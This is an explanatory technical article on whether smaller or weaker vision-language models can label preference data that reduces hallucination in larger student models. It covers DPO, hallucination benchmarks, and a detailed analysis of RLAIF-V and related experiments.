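# Smaller vision-language labelers and larger multimodal students

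## How one vision-language model's labels train another

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about images. The models also hallucinate, which means they make statements that the image does not support, such as mentioning an object that is not there. A common remedy is to train the model further on judgments of its answers, such as which of two descriptions is more accurate or whether a single claim about the image is true. Human judgments are slow and costly to collect, so many research groups get them from a second model, called the labeler. The model being trained is called the student.

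The labeler has often been a stronger model than the student, such as OpenAI's commercial system GPT-4V. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *RLAIF-V* that this merely distils a better model's ability into a worse one. It also can't help whoever trains the best model available, because no stronger labeler exists. A labeler smaller or weaker than its student would have to help in some way other than passing on superior ability, and it is not obvious that it can.

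### How the models work and why they hallucinate

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a network that connects them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. With squares 14 pixels wide, an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives 576 vectors. The connecting network, in the simplest designs a single linear projection layer, converts each vector into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the image vectors, the question and what it has written so far. The student in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) has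 these three parts, with its encoder taken from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and Vicuna as its language model. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then align them on captioned pictures, and finally tune the combined model on instructions with sample answers.

The vision encoder is much smaller than the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in this literature, the encoder has 0.4 billion parameters and the language model has 7 or 13 billion, according to *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The larger version has more capacity for language, but it receives the same visual information because both versions use the same encoder.

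Vision-language models hallucinate objects partly because the words already written can influence the next word more than the image does. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a model that captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A classifier that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model that had only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. Among the captioning models of 2018, those that hallucinated more tended to make this kind of text-driven error. Li and colleagues found something similar in the models of 2023, where about half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs behind much of the training data.

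Training text is another source of error. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points to web captions that do not match their pictures, instruction data that a language model wrote from text annotations alone, and random cropping, which can remove an object that the caption still mentions. Detail can also be lost in the encoder. New labels should help with some of these causes more than others. They can train the language model to rely more on the image vectors when it overrides evidence those vectors contain, but judging the finished sentence cannot restore detail that a frozen encoder has discarded.

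### From one photograph to a preference pair

An example from Rohrbach and colleagues can illustrate the whole procedure. Two captioning models described a photograph of a woman with a phone. One wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and the other wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. The photograph shows no bench. A single student could well produce both sentences, because a program picks each token at random using probabilities computed by the language model, so repeated runs on the same image and prompt can give different answers.

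The labeler receives the photograph, the prompt and the descriptions. It may compare two descriptions directly, or it may label each claim, such as "there is a bench", as right or wrong and prefer the description with fewer wrong claims. A contrastive scorer such as CLIP writes no text and instead scores how well each description matches the picture. The result is a preference pair, here with the plain caption marked as better and the bench caption as worse. Researchers repeat this over thousands of images. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into generation, annotation and optimization, and uses the labeler's judgment only during annotation.

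In this arrangement, unlike in ordinary imitation, the labeler contributes none of the wording. In the RLHF-V work, Yu and colleagues also tried imitation by tuning their model on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with a hallucinated object rose from 21.9% to 45.2% in a human evaluation. They concluded that the model had learned to give more detail than it could accurately perceive. This is one experiment on a 2023 model, but it shows why a better teacher's sentences are not necessarily better training data than the student's own.

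### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs to update the student's parameters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed it for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice in which each answer y has a hidden reward r(y) and a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

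The older approach fits a separate model of the reward and then uses reinforcement learning to raise it, while a penalty with weight β keeps the student near its starting point. This second problem has an exact solution. The best student gives each answer its original probability, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

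r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

where π(y) is the student's probability for the answer and π₀(y) its probability before training. Z is the same for every answer to a given image and prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. No separate reward model is necessary, and the loss depends only on the student and its earlier self:

L = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | I, x) / π₀(y⁺ | I, x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | I, x) / π₀(y⁻ | I, x)] )

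Here, I is the image, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y | I, x) is the probability the student assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, and π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the student. E is the average over all pairs. A larger β keeps the student closer to the frozen copy, which serves the same purpose as the penalty in the older method, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

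At the start of training, the student and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that after some training the first logarithm, for the plain caption, is 2 and the second, for the bench caption, is −3. The difference is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger where the student's current ordering contradicts the label. This weighting helps when the label is right, but it also applies when the labeler has mistakenly marked the bench caption as better, because the formula has no term for doubt about the label.

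*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen multimodal methods that use this loss unchanged. These methods therefore differ mostly in the answers and in who or what labels them.

### Best-of-N selection

A labeler can also improve a student's answers without training the student. In best-of-N selection, the student samples N answers to the same prompt, the labeler scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This takes extra computation for every new question, whereas DPO's extra computation happens once, during training.

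Best-of-N selection isolates the labeler's contribution rather well. If a student describes an image without hallucination 30% of the time and its samples are independent, the chance that at least one of eight is clean is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A perfect labeler would raise the student's rate to 94%, and one that chose at random would leave it at 30%. Either way, the labeler can only choose among the eight descriptions. But not every published best-of-N result tests a labeler. RLAIF-V scores the samples with the DPO-trained student's own reward, as Yu and colleagues define it, rather than with the model that labeled the pairs.

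### How researchers measure hallucination

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. A program picks out every word that names one of 80 COCO object types, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks those objects against the ones that human annotators outlined in the image or mentioned in their own captions. There are two rates:

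CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = descriptions with a hallucinated object / all descriptions

The bench caption names three objects, one of which is not in the image, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. The plain caption scores 0 on both. But the bench caption does better on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to human captions, scoring 0.87 to the plain caption's 0.54.

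CHAIR has no fixed number of items, and its values depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues found that the first LLaVA model's CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a brief description instead of a short caption. A student can also lower its rate by describing less, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and figures for these are hardly comparable with those for one-line captions.

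Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. The version from Yu and colleagues' RLHF-V work uses 300 COCO images and eight prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from each response. The response-level rate is the number of responses with a hallucinated object divided by the number that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the number of false COCO mentions divided by all COCO mentions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) still reports both rates. But *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses the name for a test with 500 images and a single prompt, so Object HalBench scores are comparable only within one protocol.

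AMBER has 1,004 images and two parts, neither of which needs a language model as judge. In the generative part the student describes each image, and software extracts the nouns and matches them against human annotations that cover 337 kinds of object. CHAIR is here the share of mentioned objects that are absent, averaged over the images, and a companion figure, Cover, is the share of annotated objects that the description includes. The discriminative part consists of 14,216 yes/no questions: 4,924 on whether an object exists, 7,628 on attributes such as color or number, and 1,664 on whether two objects touch. Its main result is F1, which combines precision (how many of the student's "no" answers are right) and recall (how many of the questions that deserve a "no" receive one) as 2PR/(P + R). The combined score, in percentages, is

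AMBER score = (100 − CHAIR + F1) / 2

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Wang and colleagues measured a precision of 93.2 and a recall of 62.4 on yes/no questions, which give an F1 of 74.7, and a CHAIR of 7.8 on descriptions. The AMBER score is (100 − 7.8 + 74.7)/2 = 83.45, which they round to 83.5. Flawless descriptions would add 3.9 points to this score and flawless yes/no answers would add 12.65, so a student can gain a good deal on AMBER while its descriptions hardly change. The 13-billion-parameter version has a better CHAIR (7.0) but a worse F1 (73.1), and its score is slightly lower, at 83.1. The capability gap between a labeler and a student, meaning the difference in their ability on a stated task, therefore cannot be inferred from their sizes.

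MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, is much smaller, with 96 image-question pairs that span eight question types and twelve object topics. GPT-4 rates each answer using object labels and a human answer, without seeing the image, and an answer rated below 3 counts as hallucinated. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with about 20% of the ratings in a manual check, in both directions. In the RLAIF-V work, human annotators agreed with 85 of 100 verdicts on which of two answers was better. With 96 items, one answer shifts the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, and sampling error alone is about five points when the rate is near 50%. Small differences between labelers on this test therefore mean very little. Yu and colleagues judged GPT-4 unreliable here, so they had people mark the hallucinations instead, and built MHumanEval from these 96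 items and 50 from Object HalBench.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), by Li and colleagues, consists entirely of questions such as "Is there a car in the image?". It has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, and half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects, or from those that usually appear with the objects in the image. Each of these three settings has 3,000 questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with three image collections and 27,000 questions. Answers are scored by simple matching of "yes" and "no". The main metric is again F1, but for "yes" answers. MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, answered "yes" to every question in the hardest setting and still had an F1 of 66.7. The same behavior would score zero on AMBER,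 where F1 is calculated for "no" answers.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A student that hallucinates less after training may still be worse than its labeler, or may have been better than its labeler all along. Weak-to-strong generalization is the case in which a stronger model, after training on a weaker model's labels, performs better than the weaker model. Work on text-only language models measures it as the performance gap recovered:

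performance gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

All three are scores on the same test, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the labeler scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 10 of 20 points, or 50%. The formula also works for hallucination rates, where lower is better. With a labeler at 40%, a student at 25% and a ceiling at 20%, the result is (25 − 40)/(20 − 40) = 75%. A negative value means the student did worse than its labeler, provided the ceiling is better than the labeler. When the labeler and the ceiling are close together, a point or two of noise can change the result a lot.

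The measure is hard to apply to vision-language models because it requires a set of correct labels for the ceiling, which few experiments have. It also requires the labeler to be evaluated on the student's test, which is impossible for a contrastive scorer if the test is to write a description. A looser alternative is the recovered share, which is the student's gain with the smaller labeler divided by its gain with a reference labeler, usually one of the student's own size. If hallucination falls by 15 points with the smaller labeler and 20 with the reference labeler, the recovered share is 75%. This shows how much improvement is lost by using the smaller labeler, but a student can have a high recovered share without outperforming either labeler.

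The two questions here are how large the capability gap between labeler and student can become before the gains vanish, and whether students surpass their labelers on held-out tests, whose images, questions and scoring model played no part in producing the labels. The second question is harder to answer with the usual benchmarks, because Object HalBench and the original POPE both draw on COCO, as do the training sets of many students. AMBER takes its images from Unsplash, a free photo site, and from the unannotated part of COCO.

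## Which experiments have a labeler weaker than the student

Few experiments on preference data use a labeler that is actually weaker than its student, even when the labeler is described as "smaller". A labeler may have fewer parameters than its student, describe images less accurately, or make more mistakes when judging answers, and it can be behind in one of these respects but ahead in another.

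### Size, describing and judging

The two labelers in the RLAIF-V work show that size poorly predicts a labeler's other abilities. LLaVA-NeXT has 34 billion parameters and OmniLMM has 12 billion. OmniLMM hallucinates more when describing images, in 19.4% of its responses on Object HalBench against 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT, but it does better on AMBER's yes/no questions, with an F1 of 89.5 against 85.4. LLaVA-NeXT is still the better judge, even though the labelers in this work judge an answer by answering yes/no questions about its claims. When Yu and colleagues had people check the resulting preference pairs, the checkers agreed with 96.7% of LLaVA-NeXT's and only 90.0% of OmniLMM's. The RLAIF-V claims come from a much wider range of tasks than AMBER's questions, which may explain why OmniLMM's higher AMBER score didn't make it the better judge.

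Training a model to judge can improve its judgments without adding parameters. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that matched human preferences on 72.2% of answer pairs, against 70.8% for a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family that was not trained to judge. The larger model led by about as much on a second benchmark, so the two are roughly equal. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to find wrong steps in reasoning. It had an F1 of 62.0, against 52.6 for a 78-billion-parameter model that it helps and 50.0 for random guessing.

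Contrastive scorers such as CLIP are an extreme case. They usually have a billion parameters or fewer and can't describe an image, yet one of them may match images to text better than the student does. Ouali and colleagues took captions into which GPT-4 had inserted an error and kept those to which the student, LLaVA 1.5 7B, gave a higher probability than the correct original. A CLIP model scored the original higher in 59% to 83% of these cases, depending on the type of error. The test covers only the student's mistakes, which numbered 61, 76 and 119 out of 1,000 captions for the three types of error. The CLIP model can correct many of those mistakes, but it could still be less accurate than the student over all the captions.

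Whether a labeler is a weaker judge than the student also depends on which answers it judges, and the student's answers are the ones that matter. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built very small judges on top of Qwen3-VL, a family of open vision-language models. Each judge averages the model's internal vectors over the words of an answer and computes a weighted sum, which takes only 2,048 trained weights for the version with 2 billion parameters. Each training pair is a web caption and a corrupted copy, for example one in which a red fence has become blue. Two judges trained on different halves of these pairs were about equally accurate on a general judging benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. Li and colleagues then retrained a judge on the student's own answers, labeled by automatic checks. It became less accurate on every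 judging benchmark, but selecting answers with it lowered the student's CHAIR rate by 5.1 points.

### What the RLAIF-V experiments compared

None of the main experiments in RLAIF-V (Yu et al.) has a labeler smaller than its student. LLaVA-NeXT 34B labeled the answers of LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter student, so the labeler was almost five times larger. OmniLMM 12B labeled its own answers. The results are easy to misread as evidence that a small labeler can train a larger student, because RLAIF-V presents its method as a way to learn from models of comparable ability and one row of the results is named "smaller labeler".

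The "smaller labeler" is again OmniLMM, which here replaces LLaVA-NeXT in training LLaVA 1.5 7B. OmniLMM is smaller than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT but 1.7 times the size of the student. It also describes images far better than the student, which hallucinated in 54.5% of its responses before training. In this comparison, training reduced that rate to 20.6% with LLaVA-NeXT as labeler and to 33.0% with OmniLMM. The experiment therefore measures the loss from using a weaker labeler, but both labelers are stronger than the student, so it doesn't directly test a labeler weaker than the student.

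### The known cases

A small labeler may also have learned its judgments from a much stronger model. If a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's judgments, it passes on some of GPT-4o's ability, and the student's improvement is partly indirect distillation from GPT-4o. Such training is common. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes collecting more human preferences and distilling large closed models such as GPT and Claude as the two main ways to train vision-language judges. The LLaVA-Critic training data combines both. GPT-4o scored about 73,000 single answers. Of about 40,000 answer pairs, GPT-4V supplied preferences for about 25,000 and people for about 15,000.

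The table gives the student's size divided by the labeler's, so a value above 1 means the labeler has fewer parameters. The first three rows are for comparison.

| Source | Labeler | Student | Size ratio | Use of the labels | Outcome | Origin of the labeler's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.2 | Training | Object HalBench responses with hallucination: 54.5% to 10.5% | General training, none as a judge |
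| Yu and colleagues | OmniLMM 12B | OmniLMM 12B | 1 | Training | Same measure: 19.4% to 4.5% | General training, none as a judge |
| Yu and colleagues | OmniLMM 12B | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.6 | Training | Same measure: 54.5% to 33.0% | General training, none as a judge |
| Yu and colleagues | OmniLMM 12B | LLaVA 1.5 13B | 1.1 | Training on reused pairs | Less hallucination on Object HalBench and AMBER | General training, none as a judge |
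| Wang, Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | Training on reused pairs | HallusionBench: 54.7 to 55.7 | Reference answers in the datasets |
| Ouali and colleagues | A CLIP model, probably 1B or less | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Probably 7 or more | Training | Less hallucination on AMBER | Web images and their captions |
| Xiong and colleagues | LLaVA-RLHF reward model, probably 13B or less | LLaVA-OneVision 72B | Probably 5.5 or more | Training | MMHal-Bench rating: 3.61 to 3.67 | Human preferences |
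| Wang, Gao and colleagues | VisualPRM 8B | InternVL2.5-78B | 9.8 | Selection among 8 answers | Average of seven reasoning tests: 46.0 to 51.9 | Sampled solutions, checked for correct results |
| Li and colleagues | Small judge on Qwen3-VL, probably the 2B version | Qwen3-VL 8B | Probably 4 | Selection among 16 answers | CHAIR rate 5.1 points lower | Corrupted web captions, then automatic checks |

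The closest match to the question is the LLaVA-RLHF reward model, which Sun and colleagues trained on human preferences in 2023. Xiong and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own judges, which were always the same size as the student they trained. The reward model is much smaller than its 72-billion-parameter student and comes from an older, weaker generation of models. The LLaVA-RLHF chat model scored only 2.02 on MMHal-Bench in Yu and colleagues' tests, while the student scored 3.61 before training in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4 as grader, but the gap is wide. Training on the reward model's labels raised the student's rating by only 0.06, which is negligible on a test with 96 items, so there is hardly any sign that it reduced hallucination. The student improved more clearly in general visual conversation, where its score on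 one test rose from 93.5 to 103.2.

The other cases with a high size ratio each lack at least one of three things: training of the student, a measure of hallucination, or a way to compare the labeler's ability with the student's. VisualPRM only selects among finished answers, and the tests measure mathematical and other reasoning, where an error need not be a hallucination. The judges on Qwen3-VL reduce hallucination, but also by selection. Li and colleagues use the 2-billion-parameter version by default, and one of the students has 8 billion parameters, so the ratio was probably four for that student. CLIP-DPO trains its student and measures hallucination, but no common scale exists for comparing the ability of a CLIP model with that of a model that generates text.

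### Preference pairs reused on another student

In two other cases, researchers collected preference pairs for one model and then used them to train another. These cases look like good evidence about weak labelers because the second model can be larger or more capable than the first.

Yu and colleagues used DPO to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, LLaVA 1.5 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2 on the pairs from the first of OmniLMM's four rounds of training. OmniLMM had written both answers in every pair and had also labeled the pairs. The round covered 4,000 instructions, with at most two pairs for each. Hallucination fell in these models too, both in descriptions on Object HalBench and in yes/no answers on AMBER, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM.

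LLaVA 1.5 13B is the only student larger than the labeler, OmniLMM, and only by about a billion parameters. It is also unlikely to be more capable. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated almost three times as often as OmniLMM on Object HalBench, and the 13-billion-parameter version has the same image encoder as the smaller one and nearly the same AMBER score. The larger improvement in some students is not very surprising, since a model that hallucinates in half of its responses has more room to improve than one that starts at 19.4%. This result is good evidence that preference pairs can transfer between models, but not for weak supervision.

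Such pairs may not transfer at all. DPO can train on any two answers, whoever wrote them, but if the rejected one contains an error that the student would almost never make, making that error even less likely barely changes what the student writes. Two answers from different authors also differ in length, vocabulary and style, and the student can lower its loss by learning those differences instead of the factual one. When the student samples both answers with the same prompt and settings, they are similar in style and any errors are ones the student actually makes.

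In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, more accurate labels did not make up for training on answers that the student had not written itself. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the instructions from the earlier RLHF-V dataset, using three sets of preference pairs, and measured the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench. The rate was 10.1% with pairs that the student had sampled itself and LLaVA-NeXT had labeled. When they replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected, it was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were of higher quality. With the original RLHF-V pairs, where people had corrected the answers of other models, it was 28.5%.

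A comparison with VLFeedback supports the same conclusion. GPT-4V rated answers from a pool of 12 models for that dataset, and human checkers agreed with 92.3% of the pairs, slightly more than the 90.0% for OmniLMM's labels. But LLaVA 1.5 7B had a hallucination rate of 37.9% after training on VLFeedback, compared with 33.0% after training on the same number of pairs of its own answers labeled by OmniLMM. The two datasets differ in more than authorship, because GPT-4V also rated helpfulness and ethics. Li and colleagues found a more extreme effect when they trained a judge to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The judge chose correctly in only 36% of cases on a judging benchmark, which is below chance, and picked the more hallucinated caption in every best-of-N test. They attribute this to differences in author, length and style.

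To explain why OmniLMM's pairs transferred so well, Yu and colleagues suggest that models differ in the kinds of questions on which they hallucinate. They compared scores on the eight question types of MMHal-Bench and found a correlation of 0.81 between OmniLMM and LLaVA 1.5 7B. For Muffin and the first LLaVA model, which wrote two thirds of the answers in the RLHF-V dataset, the correlation with LLaVA 1.5 was slightly negative. The idea is plausible, but eight averages of 12 questions each are weak evidence for it. Both OmniLMM and LLaVA 1.5 score highest on attribute questions, and without those the correlation between them drops to about 0.46.

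Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) report the second transfer, which involves newer models, in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*. They collected 89,000 preference pairs to train Qwen2-VL-7B, then used the same pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its more capable successor. Separate copies of Qwen2-VL-7B wrote, revised and judged answers. Other models of similar or lower ability, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, also wrote answers.

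The judge also received a reference answer from the dataset, so it did not have to rely on its own view of the image. It accepted an answer only if the answer implied the reference, omitted no critical detail, did not contradict the reference and did what the instruction asked. Comparing an answer with a correct one is much easier than checking it against a picture. The labeler was weaker than the second student, but much of the knowledge in its labels came from the datasets.

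The pairs raised Qwen2-VL-7B's own score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination with controlled sets of related questions, from 50.0 to 54.3, and its POPE score from 86.2 to 87.2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less, rising from 54.7 to 55.7 on HallusionBench and from 86.2 to 86.6 on POPE. The MMHal-Bench rating rose from 3.7 to 3.9, which is within the noise of that test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more than Qwen2-VL-7B on several general benchmarks, including MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, where the gains were 2.2 and 0.8 points. This pattern may have arisen because the newer model no longer made many of the visual errors that the pairs correct.

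Wang, Liao and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction by training the weaker LLaVA 1.5 7B on the same pairs, but its performance fell. They suspect that its encoder, which takes images of only 336 by 336 pixels, could not pick up details that the answers mention. After they removed every pair with an answer of more than 150 words, the model's score rose from 25.9 to 26.7 on HallusionBench and from 84.8 to 85.7 on POPE. Their explanation fits the earlier result on imitating GPT-4V's long descriptions.

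Wang, Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the RLAIF-V data, which came from older models. Its score rose by 0.2 points on HallusionBench and 0.3 on POPE, while its MMHal-Bench rating fell from 3.6 to 3.4. The same data also did little for the older LLaVA 1.5 7B on the two yes/no tests, raising its POPE score by 0.6 points and lowering its HallusionBench score by 1.3. Qwen2-VL-7B's small gains on those tests therefore may not be because a newer student has little to learn from the errors of older models. The large improvements in the RLAIF-V work were in free descriptions, which neither HallusionBench nor POPE measures.

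## The view that checking single claims is easy enough for a weaker model

A labeler that describes images worse than its student could still be useful if labeling took less ability than describing. Yu and colleagues designed RLAIF-V around this possibility. The open models of the time gave poor ratings of whole answers, so their method asks the labeler about one claim at a time. The reasoning has three steps:

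1. Judging whether a single claim about an image is true takes less ability than writing a full description.
2. A description splits into single claims, and the verdicts on them add up to a fair judgment of the whole.
3. A model that describes images less accurately than the student can therefore label the student's descriptions well.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Checking a claim may be easier than describing an image and still be too hard for a particular labeler, whose answers would then be little better than guesses. The labeler has to be right often enough about the claims this student makes, and whether it is depends on both models.

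### How RLAIF-V scores an answer

The student samples several answers to each prompt under identical settings. A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, self-contained sentences that each state one fact. It is instructed to leave out opinions and subjective statements. It also turns each claim into a yes/no question without adding anything.

The labeler receives the image and one question at a time. A program compares the probability that the labeler gives to "yes" with the probability it gives to "no", and counts the claim as rejected if "no" is more likely. The score of an answer y is

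S(y) = −(number of claims in y for which p(no) > p(yes))

Take an invented photograph of a man on a pier, which the student describes as follows: "A man in a yellow jacket is mending a net on a pier. Two gulls stand beside him, and there is a red boat behind him." The result might look like this:

| Claim | Question for the labeler | p(yes) | p(no) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is on a pier. | Is a man on a pier? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
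| The man is wearing a yellow jacket. | Is the man wearing a yellow jacket? | 0.91 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| The man is mending a net. | Is the man mending a net? | 0.74 | 0.22 | Accepted |
| Two gulls are standing beside the man. | Are two gulls standing beside the man? | 0.12 | 0.86 | Rejected |
| There is a red boat behind the man. | Is there a red boat behind the man? | 0.46 | 0.51 | Rejected |

The answer scores −2. The labeler was nearly undecided about the boat, but this rejection counts as much as the firm one about the gulls. If a second answer leaves out the gulls but keeps the boat, it scores −1, and if a third also has two rejected claims, it scores −2. The second answer is then preferred in two pairs, while the first and third tie and form no pair.

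Suppose the photograph really does contain a red boat. The labeler was wrong about it, but it made the same mistake on the first and second answers, so the label on that pair is still correct. Because shared errors cancel, labels can be more accurate than the verdicts behind them. If a labeler is right about 80% of claims and two answers differ only in one claim, true in one answer and false in the other, the label is correct when both verdicts are right (0.8² = 0.64) and incorrect when both are wrong (0.2² = 0.04). Otherwise the answers tie and are discarded. Of the remaining labels, 0.64/0.68 or 94% are correct. If the answers have five claims each and none in common, with one false claim in the first and two in the second, the figure is only about 75%. Both calculations assume that the labeler's errors are independent. The difference suggests another reason to sample answers under identical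 conditions, since such answers are likely to overlap.

Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs for each instruction and drop those in which the preferred answer is too short, until preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length. They then train the student on the remaining pairs with DPO, using a β of 0.1. They repeat this for four rounds of 4,000 instructions each. The newly trained student writes the answers for the next round, so the labels cover errors it still makes. With eight A100 processors, collecting the data for LLaVA 1.5 7B took 48 hours and training took 6, so a labeler that needs less compute would save time in the slower step.

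The score uses the number of rejected claims because the percentage worked less well. A student can lower the percentage by adding safe claims, even if all its errors remain. When Yu and colleagues ranked answers by percentage, human agreement with the pairs fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and the trained student hallucinated in 27.1% of its responses on Object HalBench instead of 13.3%. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller difference in the same direction with a similar method.

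### Whether claims are easier to judge

Han and colleagues tested the first premise by having a student check its own descriptions, which removes any difference in ability between labeler and student. They asked LLaVA 1.5 7B short yes/no questions about claims it had made, and checked 100 of the answers by hand. When the question was whether an object was present, 94% of the model's "no" answers and 97% of its "yes" answers were correct. When the same model wrote long descriptions for Object HalBench, 25.2% of the objects it mentioned were not there. The two tests used different images, but the gap is wide enough to support the premise for objects.

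This view is less well supported for claims about attributes and relations between objects. The model's "no" answers were right 80% of the time for attributes and 77% for relations, and its "yes" answers were right 82% and 74% of the time. These percentages come from small samples, since the 100 questions covered three types of claim. There is also no comparable error rate for attributes and relations in the model's descriptions, so it is unclear whether checking such claims is any easier than writing them. Adding them to the ranking of descriptions did not help. The student hallucinated in 12.5% of its AMBER descriptions after training on object claims alone, and in 15.2% after training on all three types. Han and colleagues suspect that the less accurate verdicts are part of the reason.

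A labeler whose "no" is reliable can also miss many errors. On AMBER's yes/no questions, LLaVA 1.5 7B answered "no" to 71.5% of the questions about absent objects and to only 51.0% of those about false attributes. As a labeler, a model like this rejects few true claims but accepts many false ones. The pairs can still be mostly correct, because they depend on which answer has more rejected claims. But if the labeler never detects a certain kind of error, training won't teach the student to avoid it.

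Despite these weaknesses, self-labeling worked well. The share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's Object HalBench responses that contained hallucinations fell from 53.6% to 4.7%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell only from 15.1% to 11.5%. These experiments show that a labeler doesn't have to be better than its student, but not how much worse it can be. They also weaken the practical case for a smaller labeler, because if a student can check its own claims, the only reason to use another model is to save computation.

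Yu and colleagues tested the benefit of splitting answers into claims more directly by using the same labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, in two ways. When it gave each answer an overall score, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and LLaVA 1.5 7B trained on them still hallucinated in 53.1% of its Object HalBench responses, almost as many as before. When it checked each claim separately, agreement was 96.7% and the hallucination rate after training was 20.6%. However, the prompt for the overall score also asked about helpfulness, so the criteria changed along with the unit of judgment. A pair also counted as an agreement if the human checker found both answers equally good. The agreement figures for RLAIF-V's own pairs, including the 90.0% for the weaker labeler OmniLMM, are all consistent with a sample of just 30 pairs. Still, the difference after training is large enough that it is unlikely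 to be noise.

### What the training changed

The table shows the main results from Yu and colleagues after all four rounds. LLaVA-NeXT 34B was the labeler for LLaVA 1.5 7B, and OmniLMM 12B was its own labeler. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last two.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object (%) | 54.5 → 10.5 | 19.4 → 4.5 |
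| Object HalBench, false mentions (%) | 27.8 → 5.2 | 10.9 → 2.9 |
| MHumanEval, responses with a hallucination (%) | 67.1 → 44.5 | 52.7 → 35.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (%) | 63.5 → 32.3 | 36.5 → 32.3 |
| AMBER, F1 on yes/no questions | 77.7 → 84.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 |
| MMStar, general ability (%) | 33.3 → 35.4 | 39.7 → 40.9 |

On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucination fell by a similar proportion for both students, 81% for LLaVA 1.5 and 77% for OmniLMM. On MHumanEval, where people looked for every kind of error, it fell by only about a third for both, and LLaVA 1.5 still had an error in almost half of its answers after training. The method does best on Object HalBench because that benchmark covers only common objects, and claims about these are the ones a labeler can check most reliably.

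### The cost in other abilities

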